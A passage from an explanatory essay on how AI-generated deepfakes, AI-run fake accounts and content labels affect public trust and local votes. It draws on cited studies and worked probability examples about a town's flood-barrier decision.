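- In an earlier case, which Schiff and colleagues describe, an allegation that a video of Gabon's president was a deepfake helped to prompt a failed military coup.
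- Lawyers for Tesla argued that a court shouldn't use Elon Musk's past remarks about self-driving cars because they could be deepfakes, according to the Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute.

The Detroit claim was easy to check because so many people had seen the crowd. Residents have no such check if the only evidence against the council member is a recording of a private meeting. A court can call witnesses and order experts to examine a recording, but residents may have to vote before that happens.

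### Whether demand limits the damage

Some researchers doubt that better or cheaper fakes matter much. In the skeptical view that Schiff and colleagues summarize, misinformation makes up a small part of most people's news, reaches mainly strong partisans, and competes with many other messages. Demand therefore limits its effect, because the people who want misinformation already have more than they can watch. Suppose 500 residents will watch any video that attacks the flood barrier, and all of them already plan to vote against it. Increasing the number of fakes from ten to a thousand would not change their votes.

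Evidence about older kinds of fakes supports this view. In *Beyond Credibility*, Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler note that other kinds of visual disinformation, such as real videos in a false context, are more common than deepfakes. If basic editing does as much harm as AI, as Dan found, someone who wanted to smear the town engineer could have done it without AI.

People's existing views also affect how they judge a fake. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) analyzed online comments about an AI-generated recording used against Sudan's military. Most commenters distrusted the post containing it, but only 10.3% of comments mentioned AI, while 37% expressed distrust of the source and 15.1% expressed support for the person in the recording. These commenters were right to be suspicious, but they would probably have rejected a genuine recording for the same reasons.

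The skeptics' argument is therefore less reassuring about the liar's dividend than about fakes. People who want to excuse a politician they support can point to a claim that the evidence is fake, and one denial can reach everyone who hears about the scandal. Demand may also limit fakes less in local votes. Few residents have firm views about a barrier's engineering, so a fake video of the engineer could be the first thing many of them hear about it.

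### Fabricated agreement

AI can also make an opinion seem more widely held than it is. One person can run hundreds of accounts that write in different styles, reply to each other and seem to have reached the same view independently. AI-run accounts are already active on TikTok. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) reports that in an August 2025 study by the research group AI Forensics, fewer than half of the posts from such accounts carried any AI label.

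Such accounts mislead people who sensibly learn from others. Suppose a resident has no view on the barrier and reads ten comments, seven against it and three in favor. If each comes from a different neighbor who judged independently and is right 60% of the time, there is an 84% chance that the barrier isn't worth building. But if one campaigner's AI accounts wrote five of the seven opposing comments, the real comments are three to two in favor, and the chance that the barrier is worth building is 60%. The campaigner has misled the resident without making an argument or a false claim about the river.

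In the opinion-leader model, these accounts count as a single leader that looks like many people. Residents who are wary of copying one stranger may readily agree with what seems to be most of the town.

Knowing about the fake accounts also does harm. If half of all accounts are fake and always oppose the barrier, a comment against it should shift a resident's odds by only 8 to 7, instead of 3 to 2. She can't tell which accounts are real, so neighbors who honestly oppose the barrier lose most of their influence too.

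Fake comments can do damage even when they contain nothing of interest. In the earlier example, each resident read 20 of the town's 1,000 comments at random, and enough residents learned about the old drainage tunnel for the town to vote the right way. If someone adds 1,000 bland AI-written comments, each resident's chance of reading about the tunnel drops from 46% to 26%. Average competence then falls to about 49%, and the majority in a large town votes the wrong way.

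Fakes can also use real people's identities. *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (MPR News, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes videos that misused real people's names and photographs to attack two Democratic Senate candidates. A claim that seems to come from an identifiable person can look like independent testimony. A town could limit these tricks by checking that each comment comes from a resident, though this would discourage people who are afraid to give their names.

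### Labels, provenance and detection

Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies that offer generative AI to mark its output in a form that software can read, with a short grace period for existing systems. People who publish deepfakes must also disclose that the content is artificial, unless they publish it in a purely personal capacity. Some companies mark output with invisible watermarks, while others use C2PA, a standard that attaches a signed record of a file's origin and editing history.

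Rijsbosch and colleagues tested how well Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube label AI-generated content. They uploaded content from ten AI tools that carried standard markings, and the platforms labeled 61% of it. The platforms labeled only 33% of the deepfakes that experts had identified on sensitive subjects, and these deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views. The platforms also commonly removed the markings after upload, which makes it harder for anyone else to check a file.

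With coverage this incomplete, a missing label is weak evidence that a recording is real. Suppose platforms label a third of forgeries and never label genuine recordings by mistake. In the council member's case, with a forgery rate of 10%, an unlabeled recording raises the probability of guilt to 65%, compared with 56% if platforms labeled nothing.

People may read more into a missing label than it warrants. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, asked 1,354 people in the US and the EU to judge whether news posts with images were true. Some saw labels on AI-generated images and others saw no labels.

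| Image | Claim | Effect of labeling on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | False | Higher |
| AI-generated | True | Lower |
| Human-made | False | Lower |
| Human-made | True | No significant change |

Participants seem to have treated a label as a sign that the claim was false and the lack of one as a sign that it was true. But a label describes only how the image was made, and both real and AI images can accompany true or false claims. Overall, labels made people slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. They helped only slightly with false claims that had AI images, which people judged correctly 85% of the time with a label and 82% without. Even so, three-quarters of those who saw labels wanted them on social media.

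The experiment found no sign that labels reduce trust in true posts with unlabeled, human-made images. The greater risk seems to be that unlabeled falsehoods gain credibility. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) notes that warnings on some items similarly make the others seem more credible, an "implied truth effect" that persists even after people learn how the warnings work.

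Labels also don't seem to weaken arguments much. In a survey of UK adults, *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), people rated labeled text as less accurate, but the labels had few wider effects. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that messages about public policy moved the views of more than 1,500 Americans by almost 10 points, whether the label named an AI or a human expert as the author.

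Detection software could help where labels are missing. If a detector caught 80% of forgeries and wrongly flagged 5% of genuine recordings, a recording that passed would raise the probability of guilt to 86%. But LeeYouk notes that new generators and compression by social media platforms can make detectors less accurate. A forger with access to the detector could also keep producing versions until one passed, and then passing would prove very little.

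Another approach is to certify genuine recordings. A camera can attach a C2PA signature when it records, which would make a signed video much stronger evidence. Suppose 80% of genuine recordings have signatures and only 1% of forgeries do. With a forgery rate of 10%, a signed recording raises the probability of guilt from about 20% to 99%, while an unsigned one leaves it about the same.

So certification could make most recordings credible as evidence while making unsigned ones useless, including those that are genuine. Taking a screenshot is enough to remove a signature, and a council employee who leaked a recording might delete the file's history to avoid being identified. A newspaper could verify the recording with her and publish it without naming her, but residents would then have to trust the newspaper.
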